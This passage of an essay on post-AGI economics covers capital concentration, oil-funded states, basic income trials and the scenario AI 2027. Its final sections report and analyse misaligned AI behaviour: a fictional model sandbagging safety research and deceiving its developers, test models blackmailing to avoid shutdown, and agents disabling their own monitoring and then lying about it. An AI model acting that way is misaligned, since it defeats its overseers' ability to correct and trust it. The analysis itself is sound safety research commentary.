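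Imas thinks singers are the wrong comparison. A doctor might leave the paperwork and most of the diagnosis to AI, but patients might still pay extra for a person to deliver the news. In an experiment he described to Patel, people would pay much more for a unique art print by a human than for one by AI. When they heard that there were 500 copies, they would pay much less for the human print, but the same amount for the AI one. The experiment supports the idea that people value a connection with the artist, but it is little help in predicting how much of their income they would spend on it. Imas says economists don't have the data to predict this.

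### Heirs, and whether gaps matter

A higher return doesn't guarantee a dynasty. Great fortunes have often disappeared because the owner gave them away or the children wasted them, and dividing a fortune among heirs also shrinks each share. In the example of the two families, the richer fortune gains about 73 per cent on the other in thirty years. If it then passes to two children while the other passes to one, each child of the richer family has less than the single heir.

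Trammell and Patel reply that owners may find better ways to prevent this. Some family trusts already stop heirs from spending the money quickly, and an AI trustee might be harder to persuade. If people live much longer, fortunes will also change hands less often. Their prediction would hold even if only a few owners succeeded, because those owners' fortunes would gradually outgrow everyone else's.

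A more basic objection is that none of this matters if everyone is rich. Thompson asks why anyone would need to own robots if robots already met every material desire. Mowshowitz would accept a thousand times his wealth and freedom from ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. As with Musk's cheques, a small fraction of a much larger output would be enough to keep everyone comfortable, but somebody would still have to collect it and pay it out.

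Absolute living standards seem more important than the gap, at least for material comfort. Mowshowitz still accepts one good reason to worry about the gap, that enough wealth turns into political power. The owners of nearly everything could then decide whether the payments continue.

### What the model takes for granted

Jan Kulveit, in *post agi economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026), objects to economists who change a few numbers and assume the rest of society stays the same, and names *Capital in the 22nd Century* as an example. Kulveit argues that a property right is often just an entry in a database, which matters only while a state is willing and able to enforce it. AI systems might also come to own capital themselves, or influence what people want, as parents do with a five-year-old. Kulveit calculates that if an analysis takes for granted the usual answers to ten such questions,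 and each answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the analysis has only a 0.6 per cent chance of holding. This calculation treats the ten answers as independent, which they probably aren't, since a state that controls its AI is also more likely to protect property.

Even obedient AI doesn't guarantee that people benefit. A billionaire could set up a trust and instruct its AI managers to reinvest the profits forever. The managers could follow these orders perfectly while no living person received any of the money.

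Trammell and Patel do say that they are exploring what follows from Piketty's model and leaving aside many other effects of AGI. Kulveit does not object to a narrow model if its author clearly marks the assumptions. But Mowshowitz lists eight premises behind the argument and says four are only implicit, including that humans remain the main owners of capital and stay in control of their decisions. He thinks the conclusion obviously follows if all eight are granted.

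The defence works for the mathematics. If machines can replace workers and keep multiplying, the labour share falls whoever owns the machines, and if the machines owned themselves, the human share would fall even further. The defence is weaker for the claim that future wealth would belong to today's rich, and for the advice that readers who want a share should accumulate capital early and take unusual risks. That advice is useful only if courts still enforce ownership of shares after AI has changed nearly everything else. The proposed tax also needs a government that can take property from the richest people in history while still respecting everyone else's.

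### The labour share in 2026

The American labour share was already at a record low of 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026) notes that the share was 63.9 per cent in early 2000 and that the records go back to 1947. On a different measure, pay and benefits came to 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 could be the first year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half.

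Most of the fall in the labour share happened before today's AI existed. A chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows the share mostly between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) quotes Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr as seeing "relatively little displacement" of workers by AI so far. Economists also disagree about how to measure the share, and Imas mentions research that finds no fall at all when the accounting rules are held constant.

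Even an undisputed fall in the labour share wouldn't show that σ had risen above 1, because higher profits from weak competition or a temporary investment boom would also lower the share. If the share kept falling at its average pace since 2000, it would reach zero in about 2150, but the theory gives no reason to expect a constant pace.

Trammell suggests looking at individual products and counting all the work that went into them, including the work of making the parts and machines. He told Patel that capital's share on this measure has been stable at around 50 per cent for American computers and electronics. He expects this share to approach 100 per cent for at least some products one day, once machines run the whole supply chain, but says nothing has yet been completely automated in this sense.

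## Norway, Alaska and the oil autocracies: living on income from outside work

If wages fall towards zero as a share of income, most people will depend on a government to collect money from the owners of machines and pass it on. Trammell and Patel's tax on capital would require such a government. Several states already depend largely on income that few of their citizens work to produce, most of it from oil, and some share it far better than others.

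### A fund for services and a fund for cheques

Norway's government puts its oil and gas revenue into a fund that buys shares, bonds and property abroad. The fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). That is about $2.5 trillion, or $440,000 for each of Norway's 5.6 million people. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Norway Sovereign Wealth Fund Loses Over $30 Bn in 3rd Quarter* (2026) calls it the world's largest sovereign wealth fund. The United States would need a fund of about $150 trillion to match it per person, nearly twice Altman's 2021 estimate of the value of all American companies and private land.

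The Norwegian government spends some of the fund's money on public services rather than sending people cheques. *The budgetary rule* dates the rule governing this spending to 2001. The rule at first allowed 4 per cent of the fund's value a year, and in 2017 every party in parliament but one supported lowering this to 3 per cent. The IMF gives about 3 per cent as the fund's expected long-run return after inflation, so spending at that rate should leave the fund intact for later generations. The Norwegian Government's *The Revised National Budget* puts spending from the fund in 2026 at 579 billion kroner, which is 2.7 per cent of its value and about $11,500 per person. In the original proposal, set out in the government's *Fiscal policy in 2026*, the fund covered 26.8 per cent of budget spending. Taxes have to cover most of the rest, so Norway still needs its workers.

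Even so, a rising share of public spending relies on the fund. Hansjörg Blöchliger, writing for the OECD, reports a debate in Norway about whether the rule is still enough, given this growing dependence and the risk of a sudden fall in the fund's value. If markets cut the fund by 30 per cent, 3 per cent of what remained would be about 460 billion kroner. The government would be almost 120 billion kroner short, or about 5 per cent of its budget, which would be unpleasant but manageable. A household living entirely on a fixed percentage of such a fund would lose 30 per cent of its income.

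Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend directly from its Permanent Fund since 1982. The fund held $83 billion in September 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) lists this year's payment as $1,200, including $200 to help with energy costs. Mark Sabbatini of the Juneau Independent expected more than 600,000 people to receive it, and he attributes the extra $200 to oil prices that rose because of the Iran war.

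The dividend used to follow a formula based on the fund's earnings. Since 2017 the legislature has set the amount in budget negotiations, according to the Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024). In 2025 the governor, Mike Dunleavy, proposed about $3,900 per person, and lawmakers approved $1,000. KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) calls this the smallest dividend in the state's history, adjusted for inflation.

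The larger dividend would have cost about $2.3 billion, or 2.8 per cent of the fund, roughly the share of its own fund that Norway spends. But Alaska's lawmakers also use the fund's earnings to pay for public services. A smaller dividend may mean better schools, so the cut doesn't prove that lawmakers neglected the voters. It does show that a payment can shrink even when nearly every voter receives it. According to Fortune, some Alaskans spend the dividend on tyres or a holiday, while others need it to cope with high petrol and grocery prices. Without jobs, nearly everyone would need it for basic expenses.

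### Rulers who need few taxpayers

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from a resource instead of from taxing its citizens. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay series about AI and the social contract, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine use such states as a warning. By their figures, oil provides about 75 per cent of state revenue in Saudi Arabia and about 30 per cent in Norway.

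The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which were both desperately poor in the 1970s. Each country earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocratic ruler for decades. In Oman, public services grew quickly, and child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, child deaths fell only from 263 to 109, most people stayed very poor, and the president's small circle kept the oil money.

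So income from outside work doesn't determine how a ruler treats people, even in a dictatorship. Eibl and Hertog think rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt and want to prevent it. In an automated economy, a ruler with AI surveillance and armed drones would have much less reason to fear a revolt. Drago and Laine add that a regime that once bought off its people can always go back to repressing them.

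### Does oil keep dictators in power?

*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015), a review of research comparing many countries, finds strong evidence that oil helps autocracies last. No country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960. A statistical summary of 29 studies also found that oil had a negative effect on democracy. But most of the oil-rich countries that never democratised are in the Middle East and North Africa, so the region's history may explain part of the pattern.

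The usual explanation is that a ruler with oil money can keep taxes low and buy off opponents, so fewer people demand a say. Ross describes a rare experiment on this idea with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia, in which a "taxation" group monitored their officials more closely but a "windfall" group did not. If people watch public money more carefully when they have paid it themselves, a state that pays its citizens from AI profits may face less scrutiny than one that taxes their wages.

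The best-known challenge is Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argue that comparisons between countries mislead because some older feature of a country may explain both its reliance on oil and its dictatorship. They therefore followed individual countries over time, using data from as early as 1800, and found no link between growing reliance on resources and authoritarian rule. In many of their tests, resources even seemed to help democracy.

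Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the result holds only until the 1970s. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, other countries did so more than twice as often as oil producers, or five times as often if only large producers count as oil countries. They attribute the change to the nationalisations of the 1970s. Until then, a few foreign companies had kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries, which left local rulers little oil money to spend. Andersen and Ross also object that Haber and Menaldo examined whether oil states became more democratic, but not how much faster other states did.

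This reply is convincing about autocracies, but the results for democracies are more mixed. Wiens, Poast and Clark (2014), in *The Political Resource Curse*, studied 166 countries from 1816 to 2006. They found that greater dependence on resources made autocracies less likely to democratise but had no appreciable effect on whether democracies survived. Their data include only 72 cases of a democracy turning into an autocracy, so they could have missed a modest effect. Ross cites other studies in which oil stabilises rich democracies but endangers poor ones with weak institutions.

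Wiens and colleagues think it matters that voters in Norway, Canada and Britain already had courts, elections and a free press when the oil money arrived, because they could watch how politicians spent it. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905. Swenson and Schmoll find in *Ballots over Barrels* that Guyana's much more recent oil discovery hasn't fundamentally changed its politics in the way the theory predicts.

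But windfalls can make a democracy worse without ending it. Ross reports that local windfalls in Brazil, India and the United States, among other countries, helped incumbents stay in office. In Brazil, a 10 per cent increase in federal transfers to a town raised the corruption that auditors found by 10 to 12 percentage points, and the candidates for mayor were less educated.

The finding about timing is the most encouraging part of this research for the optimistic scenarios, because the rich democracies would already have their institutions in place when they received AI's profits, but it is discouraging for people who live under dictatorships now.

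### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine argue from five premises that AI could have the same effect as oil, but on a much larger scale and in democracies as well.

1. Governments and companies look after people partly because people earn them taxes or profits, and partly because people can remove them from power.
2. A government that gets its money elsewhere has less reason to educate people or help them earn more.
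3. AI that can do people's jobs will give both governments and companies such a source of money.
4. They will therefore stop investing in schools, wages and welfare.
5. Competition will punish exceptions, because a state that taxes its AI companies to pay everyone an income may fall behind its rivals.

The first premise is mostly right, but states also act from conviction. Many care for severely disabled people who will never pay tax and have little political power. Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions can resist incentives, but they expect incentives to win in the long run. One of their examples is the change from bronze to iron weapons. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite ruled. Iron was common enough to arm armies of ordinary men, and power spread more widely. The example is a good one, but such changes took a very long time in the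 ancient world. If habits and laws protected people for even fifty years after full automation, people would have a chance to write better laws, provided they still had the power to do so.

The fourth premise also counters the argument that jobs will survive because people prefer humans to do them. Parents may well want a human teacher, but parents without an income can't pay one, and a government that doesn't need skilled workers has less reason to pay one for them.

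The fifth premise matters more the faster economies grow. Suppose one country reinvests everything it produces and grows by 10 per cent a year, while a rival that started at the same size gives a tenth of its output to its people and grows by 9 per cent. After fifty years the first economy is about 1.6 times as large, a gap the second country can probably tolerate. But if the first doubles every year and the second grows by 90 per cent, the first is 13 times as large after fifty years. Very fast growth makes it easier for a country to afford generosity to its people, but also more dangerous unless its rivals agree to do the same.

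### Disempowerment without a rebellion

In Drago and Laine's account, powerful people stay in charge and stop caring about everyone else. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that even the powerful could lose control. It uses "alignment" more broadly than usual, to mean how well anything, including an economy or a government, gives people what they want.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that today's institutions are fairly well aligned in this sense, for two reasons. People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. Institutions also depend on human work and thought, which limits how badly they can treat people. In their view, the second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an institution that could do without people.

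AI would end the state's dependence on its people in three areas. Governments would get their revenue from AI instead of from workers. Machines would replace police and soldiers, who can refuse an order or let a hated government fall. AI would draft and interpret laws, perhaps in a form that few people could follow. Each step would look sensible at the time, since the machines would be cheaper and often better, and a government that refused might lose out to rivals that adopted them.

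This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked, because managers and ministers could hand over one decision after another to AI as their competitors did the same. Solving alignment in the usual sense therefore wouldn't prevent it. At first people might be rich but have little influence. In the worst case they would struggle to get food, because AI-run businesses could outbid them for land and energy.

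The usual remedy for lost wages is redistribution, and Kulveit and colleagues see a danger in that too. A government that hands out money from AI instead of taxing wages no longer depends on its citizens' work, and they come to depend on its payments. Redistribution is still better than leaving people with neither wages nor payments, but its form matters. A minister can threaten to stop a monthly benefit much more easily than to confiscate shares that people already own, although a government that controlled the courts and the police could do either.

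*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios, which it says assume that AI progresses without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption is open to doubt because people notice when they lose their jobs. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, but the economy still needs the rest, who can vote and strike. A backlash could therefore come long before people are powerless. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that AI companies will use their growing wealth to influence politics in the meantime, as tobacco companies did for decades.

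### How far AI resembles oil

AI resembles oil most closely in public finance. Both need a lot of capital and few workers, and both can fund a government that collects little tax from ordinary people. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up only 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, so rich countries are still far from living on AI profits.

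AI could be worse in some respects. Oil states still need people to run the wells, staff the ministries and serve in the army, but AI could do that work too. Oil states also know that their oil will run out, which gives them a reason to develop other industries, as Saudi Arabia is trying to do. AI doesn't run out, so a state living on income from it would not have that reason.

In other respects AI should be less dangerous than oil. Citizens can use AI models to check their government's accounts. The profits would also go first to private companies, so a government would have to tax them. Private companies kept most of the oil profits in poorer countries before the 1970s, and Andersen and Ross found no strong sign of a curse in that period. Ross also cites a study of five former Soviet states in which oil weakened institutions only where the government dominated the industry. Both findings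 raise doubts about proposals for the state to own AI companies on the public's behalf. Norway shows that public ownership can work, but Norway already had honest officials. Under private ownership, the government would still be reluctant to regulate companies whose profits it needs.

All the comparisons are also weaker because Norway and Alaska are small places in a world that still runs on human work, and most of their working-age residents have jobs or could get one. They can show how a government handles money that its citizens didn't earn, but not how it treats citizens whose work nobody needs.

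### Votes, pensions and better tools

The simplest reply to both arguments is that people could still vote. A jobless person's vote counts as much as an engineer's, and a party that promised to cut off most voters' income would lose. Wiens and colleagues' findings support this reply, and Drago and Laine themselves list voting among the reasons governments care about people.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that elections could continue but matter less and less as politicians rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass and what the law already is. Someone also has to enforce the result of a vote. A president who loses can stay in office only if officials and soldiers go along with it, and automated ones would be easier to command. The vote therefore protects people well against neglect but much less well against a small group that seizes power. A country that wants to rely on the vote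 would have to keep people in the positions where refusing an order matters most, even if machines could do those jobs better.

Another reply, from Trammell and Ho, is that rich countries already support pensioners. But pensioners have the backing of younger voters who expect to grow old themselves. They also have children and friends with jobs, and many live on money that workers pay in each month. The precedent would be stronger if governments also treated well the groups that few voters expect to join.

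AI that reliably serves its users could strengthen citizens by explaining a budget, drafting a legal complaint, or helping a million people agree on a demand. Drago and Laine want developers to favour technology that keeps ordinary people economically useful and makes institutions more trustworthy. But they expect AI to replace workers before it helps much with coordination. The government would also have AI, and probably more of it than citizens have. AI seems likely to help citizens most where courts and newspapers can still act on what citizens find.

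Drago and Laine argue that abundance alone would not make these concerns unimportant. They accept that it could keep people alive and comfortable, but they see no natural limit to greed or to rivalry between states, and they think people should worry about any arrangement that leaves them without power.

### What people do with the money

If the payments do arrive, many people fear that recipients might stop working or waste their time. Alaska's dividend is the longest test of this on a whole population. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Jones and Marinescu (2022) compared Alaska with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other states that matches Alaska before the dividend began. They found no effect on employment, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17 per cent.

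The result is compatible with some people working less when they get money. Jones and Marinescu think Alaskans spend the dividend locally, which creates jobs in businesses such as shops and restaurants and could offset any reduction in work. Under full automation, machines would do the work created by the extra spending.

The research organisation OpenResearch tested a much larger payment in a trial of 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois, with household incomes of up to three times the poverty line. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, updated January 2026) analyses the results. For three years, 1,000 participants chosen by lottery received $1,000 a month, and the other 2,000 received $50 a month for comparison. The larger payment raised the average household's income by 40 per cent.

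The people who got $1,000 earned about $1,800 a year less than the $50 group, not counting the payments. The proportion who were working or looking for work was 4.1 percentage points lower, and they worked one or two hours a week less. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. Households earned about 28 cents less for each dollar they received, so their total income rose by about 72 cents.

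Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure. Vivalt and colleagues found no increase in time spent on childcare or self-improvement, no improvement in job quality and no significant rise in new businesses or degrees. People who hoped that a basic income would pay for itself by making recipients more productive will find this disappointing. But it doesn't count against the payment if the purpose is to let people live as they choose, and Keynes thought an extra hour of rest was one of the things wealth was for. It is more troubling that recipients, who reported greater well-being in the first year, were no happier than the comparison group by the second.

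Neither Alaska nor the trial comes close to the conditions of a society without jobs.

| | Alaska's dividend | OpenResearch trial | A society without jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly payment | $1,200 in 2026 | $12,000 | Most people's whole income |
| Duration | Since 1982, with no end date | Three years | For life |
| Who receives it | Most residents | 1,000 people | Everyone |
| Paid work | Available | Available | Hardly any |

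The three-year limit probably made people more cautious. Giving up a career at 30 for a payment that ends at 33 is a serious risk, so a permanent payment of the same size might reduce work by more. The recipients also lived among people who kept their usual hours, so the trial can't measure how habits would change if a whole town received the money. Friends would then be free at the same time, and long holidays might become normal.

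It also measured how people respond when they can choose to work less, which is different from having no choice. A mother who drops one shift a week still has colleagues, a reference for her next job and some bargaining power. University of Chicago Urban Labs' *ORUS Initial Findings* (2024) points out that the early papers don't cover long-term outcomes or the effects on children. A child who grows up never seeing an adult go to work might turn out quite differently from one whose parents work slightly less.

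The recipients also did not have to worry about politics, because two non-profit organisations had promised them 36 payments. People who lived on a state income for fifty years would depend on every government elected in that time. In Alaska, the yearly payment fell by 41 per cent between 2024 and 2025.

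## AI 2027's hopeful ending: alignment solved in time

Every scheme for sharing AI's income assumes that the AI works for somebody. Amodei, in his 2024 essay, and Trammell and Patel take this for granted. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which the assumption nearly fails. An American company builds an AI that secretly works against it, notices just in time, and replaces it with one that people can trust.

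Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published AI 2027 in April 2025 with four co-authors, including the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it livelier. They published it after about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, and splits into two endings in October 2027. People lose control of AI in the "race" ending and keep it in the "slowdown" ending.

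### How the slowdown goes

By September 2027, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human and thinking about 50 times as fast. A document called the Spec sets out how OpenBrain's models should behave, but Agent-4 hasn't internalized it. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and rewarded honesty only where somebody could check it. Agent-4 therefore pursues success, treats the rules as a nuisance, and plans to make its successor loyal to itself.

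Two findings suggest that Agent-4 is misaligned. When an older model adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment research, as though they had been doing it badly on purpose. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also detect thoughts of deception and takeover where the work gives no reason for them. Neither finding is proof, and probes can raise false alarms. But a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the New York Times, and the government puts officials on a new Oversight Committee alongside OpenBrain's leaders. The committee votes 6–4 to slow down.

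OpenBrain then cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 used to communicate, so they have to write to one another in English. Researchers question isolated copies about their past work, catch them telling contradictory lies, and shut Agent-4 down. They replace it with a series of safer models. In the table, a speed of 20 means that OpenBrain improves its AI methods as much in one week as people alone would in 20 weeks.

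| Model | Date | Speed of AI research | Does it follow the Spec? | How people check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 50 to 70 | No | They mostly can't |
| Safer-1 | October 2027 | 20 | No | They read its reasoning in English |
| Safer-2 | January 2028 | Above 20 | Yes | They read its reasoning in English |
| Safer-3 | February 2028 | 200 | Apparently | Safer-2 checks it for them |
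| Safer-4 | April 2028 | Not given | Experts disagree | Tests written mostly by AI |

To stay ahead of China, the US president uses the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in an emergency, to close the AGI projects of five of OpenBrain's competitors and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 per cent, five times China's share. The two governments consider inspections, monitoring devices on chips, and switching the chips off, but choose to do nothing because neither trusts the other.

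In July 2028, the American and Chinese AI systems reach a deal. Both countries will replace their chips with new ones that run only an AI designed to enforce the treaty. But the Chinese AI, built by DeepCent, is misaligned and secretly betrays China in exchange for a share of the resources in space.

The economy then grows quickly, with a tenth of America's car factories converted to make 100,000 robots a month at first. By 2029 there are cures for many diseases, and basic income and foreign aid have ended poverty even in developing countries. Wealth inequality soars, and *AI 2027* compares a government that lives on taxes from AI companies to a poor country with giant oil fields. In the scenario, the payments continue because revenue is growing fast and politicians advised by AI are unusually generous. Equatorial Guinea's oil revenue also grew fast, but most of its people stayed poor, so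 the payments depend on the politicians' generosity.

### A forecast its authors don't recommend

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible continuation. They then looked for the most likely path from the same starting point to a world where people stay in control. They prefer slowing down to racing but reject many of the other choices in the story, and they admit that it relies on optimistic technical assumptions about alignment. By July 2026 they were recommending an international deal to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of one year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

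The dates in AI 2027 are also less firm than the title suggests. In November 2025 its team added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, while their median forecasts were somewhat later. For example, someone could give 2027 a 20 per cent chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI will probably arrive after 2030. The team also thought that the progress the scenario fits into 2027 might happen up to five times slower or faster.

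### Five years of research in three months

In AI 2027's hopeful ending, OpenBrain starts over in October 2027 and has an aligned model by January. This is more plausible than it sounds because AI does most of the research. If Safer-1 speeds up alignment research 20-fold, three months would produce five years of ordinary progress. But the factor of 20 describes research into making AI more capable, where a test score usually shows whether an idea worked. An alignment method can improve every score and still fail, as OpenBrain's did with Agent-4, so alignment research may speed up much less.

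The plan also depends on people being able to read the model's reasoning. Safer-1 has bad goals but can't act on them, because it has to reason in English and people would notice a plot. Real models are becoming harder to monitor this way. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

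Researchers can partly make up for this by looking inside the model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a system that translates a model's internal activity into plain English. They used it to find that Claude Opus 4.6's internal activity sometimes represented a situation as a test when its output didn't mention this. Such tools would have to improve quickly to give OpenBrain's researchers the clear view of their models that they have in the story.

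The pause also needs the committee's approval, and one changed vote would have left the committee tied. Fortune (2026) reports experts' view that no company can credibly slow down alone, because less cautious rivals would overtake it. Anthropic has dropped its promise to slow or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the change and that Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. In the scenario, OpenBrain can slow from a speed of 70 to 20 because the president gives it access to its competitors' computers, which a real company couldn't count on.

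### What alignment training achieved in 2026

Agent-4 goes wrong because its good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to the rest of its work. Researchers have studied the same problem in today's models and found that good behaviour sometimes carries over and sometimes doesn't.

Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways to train such behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22 per cent of trials across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes. First, training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. When the examples also included good reasons for resisting, the rate fell to 3 per cent, and with nearly three times as much data, to about 1 per cent.

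They then got the same result with a twenty-eighth of the data, using conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice. This is the most encouraging finding because the training looked quite unlike the test. The model also did better on a broader audit. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's counterpart to the Spec) and on stories about AI behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The benefits of the constitution documents also lasted through further training.

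Training directly on cases like the test was less useful than it appeared from the scores. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since some training carries over to new situations and much of it doesn't. Kutasov and colleagues admit they don't fully understand why their better methods work. For now, researchers mostly find out whether training carries over by testing the trained model. This is a reasonable way to improve a chatbot, but OpenBrain's researchers think they have only one chance with Safer-4.

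Failures have also occurred outside the laboratory. OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) describes two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the cause might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

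A developer may also be slow to notice what its own agents have done. Fortune reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by OpenAI's agents days before OpenAI connected it to its own internal testing.

Anthropic has had similar trouble. Its models broke into real computer systems during security tests that the company ran with some safeguards deliberately switched off. Calvin points out that Anthropic first told Congress a misconfiguration was the main cause, and later withdrew that account. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still attributes the incidents to poor security, but adds two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

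These incidents support AI 2027's explanation of Agent-4's misalignment better than they support the rest of its plot. If training mainly rewards finished tasks, one would expect agents to break rules in order to finish them. None of the incidents resembles Agent-4's long, secret plan to control its successor.

### Why good behaviour is only partial evidence

Small samples are one reason for caution. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 trials, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, half a million copies each doing one such task a day would cause about 1,500 incidents a day.

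More trials would solve that problem, but they would still differ from the situations people worry about. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, separates safe situations from those in which an AI could succeed in going rogue. A cashier who has never stolen from a till under a camera is probably honest, but a bank would want to know more before leaving them alone with an open vault. Today's models have mostly worked in safe situations, and nobody can safely test them in the dangerous kind. Developers can simulate a dangerous situation, but a capable model may recognise the simulation, as Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes seems to have done with its tests.

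A stronger model also does work that people can't judge. A programmer can spot a bad line of code, but AI does most of the work on Safer-4's safety tests, and the human supervisors can't keep up. This helps explain how someone can be pleased with current models and still afraid of future ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) calls most current models "pretty well aligned" but says he remains very worried about alignment in the future.

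Still, the mostly good behaviour of today's models is partial evidence that should make people somewhat more hopeful about their successors. If today's models lied and sabotaged constantly, hardly anyone would expect later ones to be trustworthy.

### Can AI solve the problem for us?

Optimists reply that alignment improves with each generation. Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on the tests in which Claude 4 models had resorted to blackmail. The trend is real, but the total number of incidents will fall only if the rate of misbehaviour falls faster than the use of AI grows. If each generation misbehaves half as often per task but does ten times as many tasks, the number of incidents rises fivefold. If models become harder to interpret, some of the apparent improvement may also reflect misbehaviour that goes undetected.

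The optimists' better argument is that AI can do alignment research, as it does in the story. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had automated researchers based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known problems, including deception and flattery. Each one read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a model for about half an hour, and kept improving the results. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced people, who had up to eight hours each. These methods also worked on tests the automated researchers hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The automated researchers did no better when they started from the humans' ideas.

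Eight hours isn't long for a person to develop a new method, so the comparison probably overstates how well the automated researchers perform relative to people. But they can work around the clock in large numbers, which is much of the reason for using them. The bigger limitation is that Chen and colleagues chose failures that researchers already know how to measure. They note that an automated researcher could be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because its mistakes might go unnoticed. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) also calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

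Agent-4 exploits this difficulty by doing most of its alignment research properly and sabotaging only the small part that might expose it. OpenBrain responds by having each trusted model check a slightly stronger one, so that people never have to judge a superintelligence directly. The plan is sensible, and the results on larger models give it some support. But a hidden fault in Safer-2 could pass to Safer-3 and then to Safer-4, and a factor of 4.7 in size is small compared with the gap to superintelligence. Kutasov and colleagues, who produced some of the best results so far, still call aligning superintelligent models an unsolved problem.

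### An AI that serves a committee

Even if all of this works and Safer-4 faithfully follows the Spec, the Oversight Committee decides what the Spec says. The committee consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. Safer-4 would therefore serve the committee, and it would serve everyone else only as far as the members want it to.

The committee's members know how much power they have, and a few fantasise about taking over the world. They therefore require the whole committee to approve any change to the Spec, and let members read each other's conversations with the AI. These rules are a good defence against one member plotting against the rest, but they don't stop the whole committee from plotting against the public.

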